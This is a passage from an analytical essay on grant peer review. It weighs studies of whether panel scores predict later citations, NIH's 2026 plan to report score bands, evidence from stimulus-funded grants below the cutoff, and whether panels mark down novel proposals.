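Now suppose that the funder pays for the top tenth of its applications. On a bell curve, the top tenth averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying by the correlation gives the average result of the funded projects:

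0.2 × 1.755 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations above the typical applicant

A funder that picked a tenth of applications at random would get zero. The same arithmetic for other correlations shows that, as the correlation rises, scores become useful to a funder well before they become fair to a single applicant.

| Correlation between score and result | Chance that the better-scored of two projects does better | Average gain from funding the top tenth (standard deviations) | Funded projects that do worse than the median applicant would have |
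|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.18 | 43% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.35 | 36% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.53 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.88 | 16% |

If the correlation between scores and results is 0.2, more than a third of the funded projects would do worse than the median applicant would have done with the same money. Even a useful panel would therefore fund many such projects. The panel's advantage over a random draw is larger for rare successes. About 2.2% of the funded projects would rank in the top 1% of all results, compared with 1% under a random draw.

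These figures are only a guide, because research results do not follow a bell curve and a few grants collect most of the citations. This skew arguably makes the last figure the most important. If a small number of projects produce most of the value, a funder should care more about doubling its share of those than about ranking the ordinary ones correctly.

### Heart and lung grants, and the question of cost

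Smaller NIH studies had led many people to expect no relation between scores and results. According to Fang and colleagues, Berg (2013) found no correlation between percentile and number of papers among just over 400 renewal applications at NIGMS. Danthi and colleagues (2014) found no correlation between percentile and papers or citations among 1,492 grants from NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, even after correcting for many variables.

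With 400 grants, a true correlation of 0.09 would fail the usual test of statistical significance more often than not, so Berg's result is weak evidence either way. Danthi's sample should usually have been large enough to detect a correlation of that size, so its null result is less likely to be due to chance, although such skewed citation counts make any test of this kind less sensitive.

*Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (Lauer et al., 2015) examined a larger sample from the same institute, covering 6,873 new cardiovascular grants from 1980 to 2011. It counted "top-10%" articles, meaning those cited more often than 90% of articles of the same type, topic and year. This measure is better than raw citation counts because it doesn't favor older papers or popular subjects. The grants produced 62,468 articles, of which 22% were in the top 10%. Better percentile scores were only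 modestly associated with more of these articles, with an AUC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

Better-scored grants also had larger budgets. When Lauer and colleagues counted top-10% articles per million dollars, the relation with percentile disappeared. The better-scored grants may have led to more top-10% articles only because they had more money.

Li and Agha's data do not fit that explanation well. Across NIH as a whole, the link between percentile and citations stayed the same when award size was held constant. But comparing grants of equal size is different from dividing output by cost. If doubling a budget raises output by only half, the larger grant looks worse per dollar even when its science is just as good.

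Output per dollar is still the more useful figure for a funder with a fixed budget, since one large award may take the place of two small ones. But it is an odd test of the panels, because NIH told reviewers to judge scientific merit without considering budgets.

### A programme with wider funding decisions

One study outside NIH's system found stronger support for peer review. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) followed a biomedical programme whose reviews the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) had run for a funder it could not name. Of 2,063 applications between 1999 and 2006, 227 won funding. Review scores accounted for 44% of the variation in citations, adjusted for each paper's age, but this figure, the study's best known, needs careful interpretation.

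The 44% figure comes from Gallo and colleagues' comparison of average citations across 21 groups of grants, each containing between 1 and 30 grants with identical scores. Averaging removes most of the luck that makes one grant succeed and another fail. Among individual grants, scores were much more weakly related to citations. When the researchers divided the grants into better-scored and worse-scored halves, the difference in citations was statistically significant, but the test result implies that the half a grant fell in accounted for only about 3% of the variation in citations.

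They also removed one extremely highly cited grant from the analysis to avoid creating a false trend. Nintil objects that impactful science is all about such grants. It had an excellent score of 1.3 on a scale where 1 is best, so keeping it would have made the panels look better. One grant cannot show that panels recognise breakthroughs, but removing it excludes the kind of result many funders hope for. Even without it, 30% of the funded projects accounted for 89% of the citations.

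Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018) later analysed the 227 grants individually in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*. They restored the outlier and used the logarithm of citations so that one very large value could not dominate the results. The best-scored applications had a predicted citation count about double the average for their field and year. A third of the grants had no citations.

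Gallo and colleagues suggest three reasons why these panels might have predicted results better than NIH's. AIBS recruited new reviewers each year to fit the applications that came in, while NIH mostly uses standing groups. The programme had no resubmissions, whereas an NIH application may score well because the applicant made changes that previous reviewers asked for. And the funder supported applications further down the ranking, which gave a wider range of scores to compare. Nintil doubts the last reason because the programme's success rate had fallen to 8% by 2006, but a funder that rejects nearly all applications can still choose some awards from well down the ranking. With only 227 grants, the differences from the NIH results could also be partly due to chance.

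### Reviews of the literature, and evidence from elsewhere

In *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018) drew on 105 papers and concluded that peer review is at best a weak predictor of future performance. They rated the evidence for this as "agreement", the second-highest of their five levels, which means that a number of well-conducted studies agree. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research, a public funder, commissioned the review while it was reconsidering its own procedures.

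Their verdict fits the figures above, but the studies behind it are more mixed than it suggests. Guthrie and colleagues cite six comparisons that found no association between application rankings and later citations or papers, and two that found a weak one. When the true association is weak, some studies will detect it and others will miss it, so counting the studies on each side is a poor way to decide whether it exists.

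In Fang and Casadevall's opinion, reviewers can usually identify the top 20–30% of applications, but finding the top 10% is "impossible without a crystal ball or time machine". The NIH data do not support this as a general rule. Li and Agha found that the relation between scores and results was steepest at the very top, and in Fang's reanalysis only the best two or three percentiles stood out from the rest. The claim fits applications ranked just below those better, and most of the hard decisions fall there.

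Almost all of this evidence comes from American biomedicine. Guthrie and colleagues mention Dutch research that also challenges panels' ability to select the best work. They also mention a study by Galbraith and colleagues, in which reviewers' opinions only weakly predicted whether small businesses' early-stage technologies would succeed commercially. That study is useful because commercial success is a very different outcome from citations. There is still little evidence about physics, the social sciences or the humanities, where panels judge other kinds of work and citations build up at different speeds.

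### NIH's proposal to replace scores with bands

NIH asked for public comment on its August 2026 plan to withhold final scores in notice NOT-OD-26-088. The working group behind the proposal had reviewed the literature on how well scores predict scientific outcomes, and one of its starting points was that scores are "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability".

Panels would score applications as before, and NIH would still calculate a final score for each one they discussed. But applicants, programme staff, institute leaders and advisory councils would see only a band: "most competitive" (the best quarter), "competitive" (the second quarter) or "not discussed". NIH would still send out written critiques and the assigned reviewers' scores on individual criteria.

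NIH argues that exact scores receive too much weight, and that bands would direct attention to reviewers' written comments and give staff more room to consider health priorities, the workforce and the balance of the portfolio. NIH's *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026) adds that the bands are wide enough to avoid "artificial pay lines". That is only partly true, because applications at the 25th and 26th percentiles would fall in different bands despite differing no more scientifically than neighbours at any other cut-off.

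In 2016, Fang and colleagues similarly suggested that reviewers only identify the top fifth of applications and let the funder choose among them, at random or according to its own priorities. NIH has adopted the second option.

Opponents reply that an imprecise score is still informative. The Society for Neuroscience objects that reviewers' scores would be hidden from the people who make and oversee funding decisions, so peer review would only screen applications for eligibility, and administrative priorities would decide which eligible applications were funded. Congress and the public would also find it harder to notice when an institute had passed over the applications its reviewers rated highest. AIBS (2026) also opposed the change, and the Open Research Funders Group raised concerns and offered alternatives in *ORFG Responds to NIH RFI on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026).

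Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, stresses the practical problems. A rejected applicant in the "competitive" band could not tell whether their proposal had narrowly missed funding or needed a complete redesign. Programme staff might also build undocumented "shadow rankings" from the critiques. That seems likely, because they would still have the criterion scores.

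Because success rates have fallen, it now matters how much NIH would lose by ignoring differences within the top band. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a blog post by a pseudonymous biomedical scientist, reports that about 13% of applications succeeded in the 2025 fiscal year, down from about 20%. NIH funded nearly all applications only up to the 4th percentile, and many with single-digit percentiles were not funded. At a 13% success rate, about half of the "most competitive" band would go unfunded even if every award came from it.

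If scores correlate 0.2 with results, funding the best-scored 13% of applications gives an average result 0.33 standard deviations above the typical applicant's. Choosing the same number at random from the top quarter gives 0.25. Letting staff choose from that band would therefore keep about three-quarters of the benefit of scoring, even if they chose no better than chance. The loss would be greater if scores are most informative at the very top, as Li and Agha found, and smaller if staff can tell which applications in the band are better.

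There is a little evidence that NIH staff can sometimes pick good projects that panels scored poorly. About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's sample had percentiles worse than 50, and NIH must have funded most of them as exceptions. These grants did better than their scores would suggest, and among them, those with worse scores had more citations. But staff who overrule a panel for only one award in a hundred presumably have a strong reason each time. They may not do as well when choosing half of a long list, and they may choose with goals unrelated to scientific promise. After comparing awards with the scores he or she remembered from one review group, DrugMonkey suspects that NIH was in effect already choosing this way in 2026.

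Marcum proposes publishing the full scores of every application, funded or not. Researchers could then see which applicants panels had rejected and how far their scores fell short, though they would still have to find out what happened to the rejected ideas.

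## What rejected proposals show, and what citations leave out

Studies that compare funded grants with one another cannot show what a panel lost by rejecting other proposals. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, went further, arguing that correlating funded grants' percentiles with their citations is not a valid test of peer review. Both worked at NIH's Center for Scientific Review, which runs most of the agency's review groups, so they had an interest in discounting results that made peer review look bad. But their argument has four premises, and some of them also give reason to doubt the results that favor peer review.

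### Four objections to the usual test

Lindner and Nakamura examined 39,337 applications for new R01 grants from 2007 and 2008. NIH funded 17.4% of them, and 97% of the funded ones had a percentile of 30 or better. Studies of funded projects therefore cover a narrow range of scores, and this range restriction hides part of whatever skill the panels have. In an extreme case that Lindner and Nakamura cite, would-be pilots' scores on a selection test correlated 0.64 with success in training, but only 0.18 among the top 13%. Range restriction weakens the negative findings but not the positive ones, since Li and Agha found their link between scores and citations despite it.

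Applications funded despite scoring below the funding line are not a random sample either. About 15% of the funded applications were chosen over others with better scores. NIH's institutes funded roughly one in six applications between the 25th and 30th percentiles and fewer than one in 32 between the 35th and 40th, and staff picked the ones they thought stood out. This selection makes poor scores look less informative than they are, which again weakens the negative findings. The objection matters little for the best ten percentiles, where NIH funded about 95% of applications and staff had almost no choice to make.

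Projects also change after review. Institutes awarded less money and time than applicants had requested, and applications with worse percentiles had larger cuts and longer waits for the award. Lindner and Nakamura infer that staff used the negotiations to repair weaknesses, so the project carried out was not the one the panel had scored. If the worst-scored projects improved most, the studies understate the panels' skill. But the cuts could also make panels look better than they are, because a project with less money and time should produce fewer papers whatever its merit. Li and Agha still found a link when they held award size constant, but that does not account for the repairs.

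Because citations do not measure scientific value, the last premise, their correlation with scores could also understate or overstate how well panels detect it. If citations correlate 0.5 with a project's true value, and reviewers' errors are unrelated to the errors in citations, then a correlation of 0.2 between scores and citations implies a correlation of 0.4 between scores and value, because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. But reviewers and the scientists who later cite the work come from the same community and may like the same topics. If scores and citations each correlate 0.45 with a topic's popularity, and popularity is unrelated to value, scores and citations will correlate about 0.2 with each other even if panels cannot detect value at all.

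Lindner and Nakamura go too far in calling these studies invalid. Range restriction and hand-picked exceptions both push a correlation towards zero, so a link that appears despite them is evidence that review scores track something. The harder problem is that they could be tracking a taste that reviewers share with the researchers who cite the work, and more data on funded grants and their citations can't settle whether they are.

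### When stimulus money reached below the line

In February 2009 the US Congress passed an economic stimulus law, the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, which gave NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years. NIH used part of it to fund applications that it had already reviewed but had lacked the money to support. By its count, it made 3,869 such awards in 2009 alone. Nearly all the applicants had written their proposals before anyone knew the money was coming, so researchers had a rare chance to observe the results of projects that panels had ranked below the funding cutoff.

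Two studies of this episode seem to disagree. *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) covered only the heart, lung and blood institute (NHLBI), while *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) covered the whole agency.

| | Danthi and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus grants | 165 | 2,790 |
| Regular grants | 458 | 9,866 |
| Outcome, per million dollars | Citations to all papers, adjusted for subject, article type and year | Citations to the project's most-cited paper |
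| Stimulus grants compared with regular ones | 6% higher median, well within chance | 13.8% lower |

At the heart institute, the typical stimulus grant was worth $1.03 million and ran for three years, compared with $1.87 million and almost five years for a regular grant. By May 2014, the stimulus grants had produced about 6.0 papers each and the regular grants 8.5. The two groups looked alike only when output was divided by cost, which tends to favour smaller grants.

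As Wang points out, finding no clear difference does not show that the groups were equal. Suppose scores correlate 0.2 with results, the regular grants came from the best 15% of applications, and the stimulus grants came from the next ten percentiles. The two groups should then differ by only 0.14 standard deviations, and a comparison of this size would detect such a gap about one time in three. The result is therefore consistent with panels having either modest skill or none.

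NHLBI did not choose its stimulus grants at random. Its published plan was to fund "highly meritorious" applications between percentiles 15.1 and 25.0, or between 20.1 and 30.0 for new investigators, provided the work could bring significant advances within two years. Projects chosen for quick results have an advantage in a comparison that counts results only through 2014.

Park and colleagues studied twenty times as many grants, so they could detect smaller differences. They compared stimulus and regular projects that had answered the same funding announcement. Regular projects were 2.2 percentage points more likely to produce a paper in the top 5% for citations, while the two groups were about equally likely to publish nothing. Li and Agha similarly found that scores helped identify exceptional work but not avoid failures. Stimulus projects had started later on average and so had less time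 to collect citations, but the gap persisted when Park and colleagues compared only projects that began between May and September 2009. A deficit of 14% is also well within the margin of error of the heart institute's figures, so the two studies don't really conflict.

Most of the gap disappeared once Park and colleagues adjusted for features of the projects and their teams, such as team size, recent grant income and the institution's record. They suggest that NIH may have little insight beyond what such features reveal. That interpretation is doubtful, because they measured team size by counting the names on the papers that later came out of each project. Panels could not have seen that number, and it rises when a project does well, so adjusting for it can remove a real difference in quality.

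A third comparison adds little. In a study of NIH's small-business awards, summarised by Gowder for the innovation-policy organisation SSTI, 479 regular winners did as well as 19 stimulus-funded ones, or slightly better. A group of 19 firms can reveal only a very large difference.

On this evidence, projects just below the line do slightly worse on average than those above it. Park and colleagues had no scores, so they could not compare the last projects above the line with the first below it, where the difference is presumably smaller still. A funder with some extra money would lose little by funding projects further down its list. The stimulus funding shows almost nothing about the applications that panels rated poor, since hardly any of them received it.

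### Rejected applicants and rejected papers

Other studies have looked at applicants rather than projects. The best known, *Past performance, peer review, and project selection* (van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff, 2009), examined 1,186 applications to the Dutch research council for the social and behavioural sciences, which funded 275 of them. Over roughly the three years before the decision, successful applicants had published an average of 4.5 papers and collected 36 citations, against 2.7 papers and 16 citations for the rest. But the 277 best rejected applicants averaged 6.9 papers and 48 citations, well above the funded group.

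This result was almost inevitable, so it doesn't prove that the council passed over its best people. The comparison is between the most-cited 30% of the rejected group and everyone in the funded group, including those with weak records. If the council had chosen at random, the top 30% of rejected applicants would have beaten the average funded applicant by more than a standard deviation. Even with a correlation of 0.5 between the council's ranking and past record, they would come out ahead, at about 0.9 standard deviations above the typical applicant, compared with 0.66 for the funded group.

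Differences between fields add to the effect. Psychologists in the sample averaged 48.5 citations and lawyers 2.0, so a list of the most-cited rejected applicants will contain many psychologists. Within single disciplines, van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff found no significant difference between the funded applicants and the best rejected ones. The study also covers only applicants' records before the decision, and a council that wants promising projects has good reason to depart from those. The study does establish that the council had many more credible applicants than grants.

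Rejected papers are easier to study than rejected grant proposals, because they usually appear in another journal and collect citations there. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Papers that editors and reviewers had rated lower received fewer citations once published, so the judgements had some value. But the journals had rejected the 14 papers that became the most cited, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

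The 14 misses are less damning than they sound because such journals reject nearly everything. A journal that accepted 6% of its submissions by lottery would have a 42% chance (0.94 to the power of 14) of rejecting all 14 papers in any given set. The finding is still uncomfortable for the editors, since editors with real skill at spotting exceptional papers should have caught at least one or two, and publication in a famous journal would itself have attracted citations. Wang cites the study for a more charitable point, that rejected work can succeed for reasons no panel could have foreseen. Grant panels have a harder task than editors because they judge plans rather than finished results.

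### Separating the grant from the choice

When funded applicants later do better than rejected ones, the panel may have chosen well, or the money may have helped. Suppose funded applicants average 50 citations a year and rejected ones 40, but among those closest to the funding line, funded applicants average 46 and rejected ones 42. If applicants that close to the line were equally good to begin with, the difference of 4 is the effect of the money. If the money helps everyone equally, it explains 4 of the overall gap of 10, and the panel's choice explains the other 6.

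The most favourable figure in the literature comes from *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* (Gallo and Glisson, 2018), a review of 48 studies. Of the studies that compared funded with unfunded applicants, 91% found at least some predictive validity, against 71% of those without such a comparison. The 91% is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of those studies measured output after the award and so credit the panel with any effect of the funding itself. Others, like the Dutch study, used only applicants' past records.

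Studies comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff suggest that a grant does little for a researcher's publications. The economists Jacob and Lefgren (2007) studied this at NIH, and later estimated that a grant of about $1.7 million led to one additional paper over five years, as reported in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026). One likely reason is that applicants rejected by NIH find money elsewhere. *Getting off to a flying start?*, by Non and van Honk, compared winners and narrow losers of a Dutch grant for young researchers to work abroad, and found no significant effect on papers, citations or the chance of leaving academia.

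Stavropoulou and Viney studied 814 finalists for early-career awards from the UK's Medical Research Council, of whom 408 won. They weighted the two groups to match on age, earlier grants, publications and other characteristics. Winners later raised more research money, but the groups did not differ significantly in papers or citations. Winning was associated with more citations among women but not among men. The weighting could not account for merits that only the board had seen, such as a strong research plan. Any such merits should have raised the winners' citations, as should the money, so the lack of a detectable overall difference suggests that neither had much influence on citations among finalists.

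Winning a grant does help researchers win more funding. In Dutch research by Bol and colleagues, reported in The Scientist's *Study*, early-career applicants who narrowly missed an award won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those who narrowly won one. Those who missed out were also less likely to apply again. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis across fourteen programmes run by six funders and found a smaller effect. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, 20% of early winners and 18% of early losers later won a grant from the same funder.

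Traag and colleagues also examined a finding that seems to count against panels. Among people who apply again, those who narrowly lost the first time have higher citation rates than those who narrowly won. Earlier researchers thought that failure had made the losers stronger. Traag and colleagues suspect instead that losers with weaker records mostly stop applying, which leaves the stronger ones in the comparison. When they included everyone near the funding cutoff, whether or not they applied again, winners and losers had about the same citation rates.

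A later grant is therefore a poor measure of whether the first panel chose well, because the first award partly causes the later one. Even the best near-miss study compares people, while most panels choose between projects. An applicant who narrowly missed funding and went on to a successful career may have dropped the rejected idea.

### What citations leave out

Most of these studies still rely on citations, and what citations miss matters more for some kinds of research than for others. Medical research, for example, is supposed to improve treatment, but few papers visibly reach doctors. *Tracing the path of 37,050 studies into practice across 18 specialties* found that about 1.5% of 2.4 million medical papers from 2011 to 2020 appeared in UpToDate, a reference work that clinicians consult. Crediting a single grant with a new treatment is harder still, as Gallo and Glisson note, because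 treatments grow out of large bodies of work. A report that changes government policy may also never enter a citation database.

Citation counts also understate the value of negative results. A project that shows a popular drug target to be useless could save ten other laboratories years of work and earn almost no citations. Lindner and Nakamura cite evidence that authors prefer to cite strong positive results over equally relevant weak or null ones, and many null results never appear in print. Gallo and Glisson found that a third of the 227 grants in the AIBS programme had led to no publications. These grants had slightly worse scores than the others, with a median of 1.9 against 1.7 on a scale where 1 is best. Gallo and Glisson count all of them as panel errors. Some probably were, but a count of papers cannot distinguish a laboratory that achieved nothing from one that tested a reasonable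 idea properly, found that it failed and moved on.

Citations don't guarantee that a result is correct. Lindner and Nakamura point to research showing that even papers with more than 1,000 citations often turn out to be wrong or impossible to reproduce. A citation that disputes a result also counts as much as one that builds on it. A panel that marked down an exciting but flimsy proposal would therefore look mistaken while the result stayed popular.

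Field size also distorts citation counts. In the journal rankings that van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff used, the most-cited sociology journal would not have made the top tenth in psychology. Adjusting for field, as Danthi and colleagues did, allows a sociologist to be compared with a psychologist, but it assumes that the average paper is worth the same in every field. A panel choosing between a crowded field and a neglected one has to judge whether work in one is worth more than work in the other, and the adjustment removes that difference from the count.

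### What a better test would need

Like *Predictive validities*, Lindner and Nakamura say a proper test needs a random sample of proposals from the whole range of scores. Some funders' lotteries partly meet this requirement. Lindner and Nakamura also require that projects go ahead unchanged after review and that the outcome measure reward valid results. The ban on changes seems unnecessary, because a funder wants to know how well its whole procedure works, including improvements made after review, and could record what changed.

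Choosing an outcome measure is the harder part. Only a quarter of the studies that Gallo and Glisson reviewed used more than one. A funder could ask assessors who do not know the original scores to judge, perhaps ten years later, what each project had established and who had used the findings. The assessors would have to give credit for well-executed null results, and the funder could pay to repeat the experiments behind a sample of the main findings. Some assessors should be people who use the research, such as clinicians or engineers, because assessors from the same circle as the original panel might share its tastes and confirm its mistakes.

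The same assessors would also need to find out whether anyone later did the work described in the rejected proposals, who funded it, and what came of it. Citation databases are organised by author and paper, so someone would have to trace each idea by hand.

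## Whether panels mark down new ideas

Many people who study or run funding schemes expect the most original ideas to fare worst in grant review. The Research Council of Norway states in a policy brief that "numerous studies document this novelty bias". Wang reads the review by Guthrie and colleagues as showing that a bias against innovative work is the clearest documented effect of grant review. Reviewers would share such a bias, so adding more of them would not remove it.

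Low scores for new ideas reflect bias only if three claims are true. Novel proposals must score worse than comparable conventional ones, the gap must be larger than any real difference in what the two kinds are likely to achieve, and the gap must come from how reviewers judge proposals rather than from who applies or how well they write. There is fair evidence for the first claim and much less for the other two.

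### Novel, risky, distant, interdisciplinary

A proposal's novelty is the degree to which it combines ideas, methods or sources that nobody has combined before. Its risk is how widely its possible results vary, from failure to great success. Its distance from a reviewer is the gap between its topic and that reviewer's own work. An interdisciplinary proposal draws on more than one field.

Novelty and risk don't always go together, as two imaginary proposals show. The first team wants to match a hospital's sleep recordings with readings from the city's street-noise sensors. Nobody has combined these data before, but both sets already exist, the statistics are routine, and the answer will be useful whatever it is. Suppose the results have an equal chance of being worth 25 or 35. The second team wants to test a higher dose of a dementia drug from a class that companies have tried many times.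 Nothing about this trial is new, but it has a one in ten chance of producing results worth 210 and will otherwise produce results worth 10.

Both proposals are worth 30 on average, but the standard deviation is 5 for the noise study and 60 for the drug trial. A reviewer who cares only about average results should score them equally. A reviewer who dislikes risk will prefer the noise study, while one who distrusts unfamiliar combinations will prefer the trial. If a funder's panels kept rejecting proposals like the trial, the funder would be wrong to conclude that the panels disliked new ideas.

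Distance depends on who is reading. A sleep specialist is close to the noise study and far from the drug trial, and the reverse is true for a dementia specialist. The noise study is equally novel whichever of them reads it. It also crosses disciplines, but much novel work does not. For example, a mathematician may be the first to combine two techniques from the same branch of mathematics. Combining disciplines is not always new, either. Biochemists have been combining biology and chemistry for more than a century.

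Researchers often use one of these properties as a proxy for another. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, measured risk by the novelty of applicants' earlier papers, though they acknowledged that novelty is only one dimension of risk. The title of the published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), describes what they measured more accurately.

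### Do novel proposals score lower?

The most careful study of proposals themselves is *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), an experiment within a real competition for research ideas about endocrine disease at an American medical school. The organisers recruited 142 accomplished researchers from the school and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 short proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Reviewers worked alone and did not know who had written the proposals.

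A librarian labelled each proposal with terms from the standard index of medical subjects. A proposal with 12 terms contains 66 pairs, and Boudreau and colleagues calculated the share of pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of medical papers. They ranked the proposals by this share. They measured the distance between a proposal and a reviewer's own work by comparing the proposal's terms with those of the reviewer's publications.

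After adjusting for topic, the applicant's publication record and features such as length, the researchers estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel. That is a very large difference, slightly more than the standard deviation of all scores (2.6). It came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, scores rose with novelty, so reviewers seem to have wanted some originality but not a great deal. The Norwegian brief quotes the team as saying that evaluators "uniformly and systematically" give novel proposals lower scores. That wording comes from a 2012 working paper, and the published results do not support "uniformly".

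The experiment assigned reviewers to proposals at random, so it gives strong evidence about how a reviewer's distance from a topic affects scores. Reviewers furthest from a proposal's topic scored it about one point higher than those closest to it. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more of a proposal's flaws. Wang cites the same experiment for the opposite finding, that evaluators mark down work far from their own. Veugelers and colleagues cite it as showing that close reviewers are especially harsh on novel work, but the experimenters tested for this and found no such effect.

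The evidence about novelty is weaker, because nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random. The simple correlation between novelty and score was only −0.03, and the penalty appeared after the adjustments. These required details available only for applicants from within the university, so the estimate uses 689 of the 2,130 scores, covering at most 72 proposals. All scores of a proposal share the same novelty value, so the effective sample is a few dozen. Boudreau and colleagues find it reassuring that their adjustments explained almost as much of the variation in scores as a separate adjustment for every proposal would have. With so few proposals and so many topic terms, this may also mean that the model had nearly enough adjustments to fit each proposal individually, and estimates from such models are fragile. An earlier paper by Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues reported a more modest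 penalty, with one standard deviation more novelty lowering a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points.

Two studies of public funders looked at applicants' earlier papers instead of their proposals. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, examined all 255 applications between 2008 and 2012 to Sinergia, a Swiss scheme for collaborative breakthrough research. They counted a scientist as novel if, in the previous three years, the scientist had published a paper citing a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. To exclude combinations that led nowhere, they also required at least 20 later papers to have cited the same pair.

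Applications led by a novel scientist scored 0.70 points lower on a six-point scale, after adjusting for the team's record and the type of project. Their chance of an award was 31 percentage points lower, in a scheme that funded 45% of applications. The raw gap was smaller. Novel scientists led about 35 applications, of which about 10 (29%) won awards, compared with 47% for everyone else. If six more of the 35 had won, the two groups would have had nearly the same success rate. When Ayoubi and colleagues required 25 later uses of a journal pair instead of 20, the estimated gap in the chance of an award shrank to 20 percentage points, and the difference in scores was no longer statistically significant.

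Teams with a few novel members did about as well as teams with none. Only teams with more than two-thirds novel scientists received significantly lower grades. Like the medical school's reviewers, the Swiss panel seems to have objected mainly to high levels of novelty. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin later reported that the Swiss funder had made Sinergia's requirement for novelty more explicit to applicants and reviewers.

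The European Research Council (ERC) offers a larger sample. It was founded to support "high risk/high gain" research, and its governing Scientific Council reminded panel members of this before they began. Veugelers and colleagues analysed about 8,700 applications from 2007 to 2013. About 14% of applicants had, in the previous five years, published at least one paper in the top 1% of their field for novelty. The novelty measure also used first-ever pairs of cited journals, and it gave more weight to pairs from distant areas of research.

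These applicants were less likely to win than others with similar publication counts, fields, countries and career stages. One can convert the statistical model's estimate of the penalty into a percentage for an applicant who would otherwise have a 10% chance of winning, roughly the average at the time.

| Papers in the previous five years | Chance of an ERC grant |
|---|---|
| None in the top 1% for novelty or for citations | 10% (assumed) |
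| At least one in the top 1% for novelty only | 7% |
| At least one in the top 1% for citations only | 20% |
| At least one in each | 15% |

An applicant with a highly cited paper was therefore still about a quarter less likely to win a grant if he or she also had a highly novel one. As at the medical school, though, the penalty appears only after adjustment. In the raw figures, applicants with highly novel papers did not do clearly worse overall, probably because prolific researchers are more likely both to win grants and to have written at least one highly novel paper.

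In their main estimates, Veugelers and colleagues report a larger penalty for early-career applicants (−0.21 on the model's scale) than for established ones (−0.17), but the difference is well within the margin of error. The penalty was smaller when they counted papers in the top 5% for novelty, which again suggests that panels mainly mark down extreme cases.

Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, replied in Science|Business that the study captures one specific kind of novelty and that the difference in success rates is slight. She also said that the difference does not appear among senior applicants, but the 2022 version of the paper reports a statistically significant penalty for them. She added that the ERC already knew that proposals spanning two fields were slightly less likely to succeed, and she thinks many of the novel applicants belong to this group. If so, part of the problem is that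 a proposal goes to a single panel that understands only half of it, and a second panel's opinion might help. Bromham and colleagues (2016) likewise found that among more than 18,000 Australian proposals, the more interdisciplinary ones were less likely to win funding.

Panels likely mark down very novel work, though probably by less than the largest estimates. Each of these studies has a serious weakness, but they used different measures in different countries and all found a penalty. The Swiss and European studies could not measure how novel the proposals were, and a scientist who has published an unusual paper may well propose something ordinary next.

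### Is the penalty larger than it should be?

A lower score is correct if novel proposals are worth less on average, and Boudreau and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out. They do ask why reviewers did not disagree more about novel proposals if the scores reflected true prospects, since the results of novel projects should vary more. But reviewers can agree on a score even when a project's possible results vary widely. Ten reviewers could all see that a drug trial has a one in ten chance of success and give it the same score.

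The main evidence that novel work is worth more than panels think comes from published papers. In *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), Jian Wang (not the Wang who wrote about golden tickets), Veugelers and Stephan found that papers citing combinations of journals never before cited together received more citations on average, with a wider spread. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to become highly cited, and also more likely to be among the least cited. Recognition came slowly and often from distant fields, and the papers tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors, a measure of how often a journal's recent papers are cited.

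This pattern can mislead panels in two ways. A panel that judges applicants by recent citations and famous journals will undervalue people whose novel work is not yet widely recognized. A panel drawn from one discipline may get no input from the distant fields where that work is most useful. ERC panels faced both problems, since each handled 100 to 200 applications in the first stage and probably relied on quick signals of an applicant's standing.

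Yet a higher average among published papers does not show that novel projects are worth more, because many failed projects never lead to a paper. Suppose that 80 out of 100 conventional projects produce a paper, averaging 40 citations, while only 40 out of 100 novel projects do, averaging 60. If failures count as zero, conventional projects average 32 citations and novel ones 24. A panel that wanted the highest average would then be right to mark down the novel proposals, but a panel that wanted a few exceptional results might be wrong to do so.

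Li and Agha, however, found that better-scored NIH grants led to more of the most-cited papers. As Nintil notes, they argued from this that reviewers were probably not failing to reward risky projects with the potential for great influence. This is reasonable evidence that panels do not simply prefer dull work. But a highly cited paper need not be novel. A panel could pick the best conventional proposals and reject most unconventional ones, and data on funded grants would look much the same.

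Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied NIH renewals, where a researcher asks for more money to continue a funded project. According to Wang, they found that reviewers appear to penalise investigators who change direction. Renewals are a useful case because reviewers can see what the first grant achieved. But a change of direction is not necessarily novel. A cancer researcher who turns to diabetes may be using standard methods in a crowded field. The penalty may also be justified, since researchers who change topic lose some of the advantage of experience. Showing that reviewers were too harsh would require comparing what these researchers later achieved with what equally scored researchers achieved without changing direction.

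A stronger argument that panels are too hard on new ideas is that reviewers treat uncertainty as a defect of a proposal, which is what Franzoni and Stephan (2023) argue, according to Wang's summary. Science|Business gives an example from the ERC, where some panel members felt that with so much money involved, "we cannot afford that this would fail".

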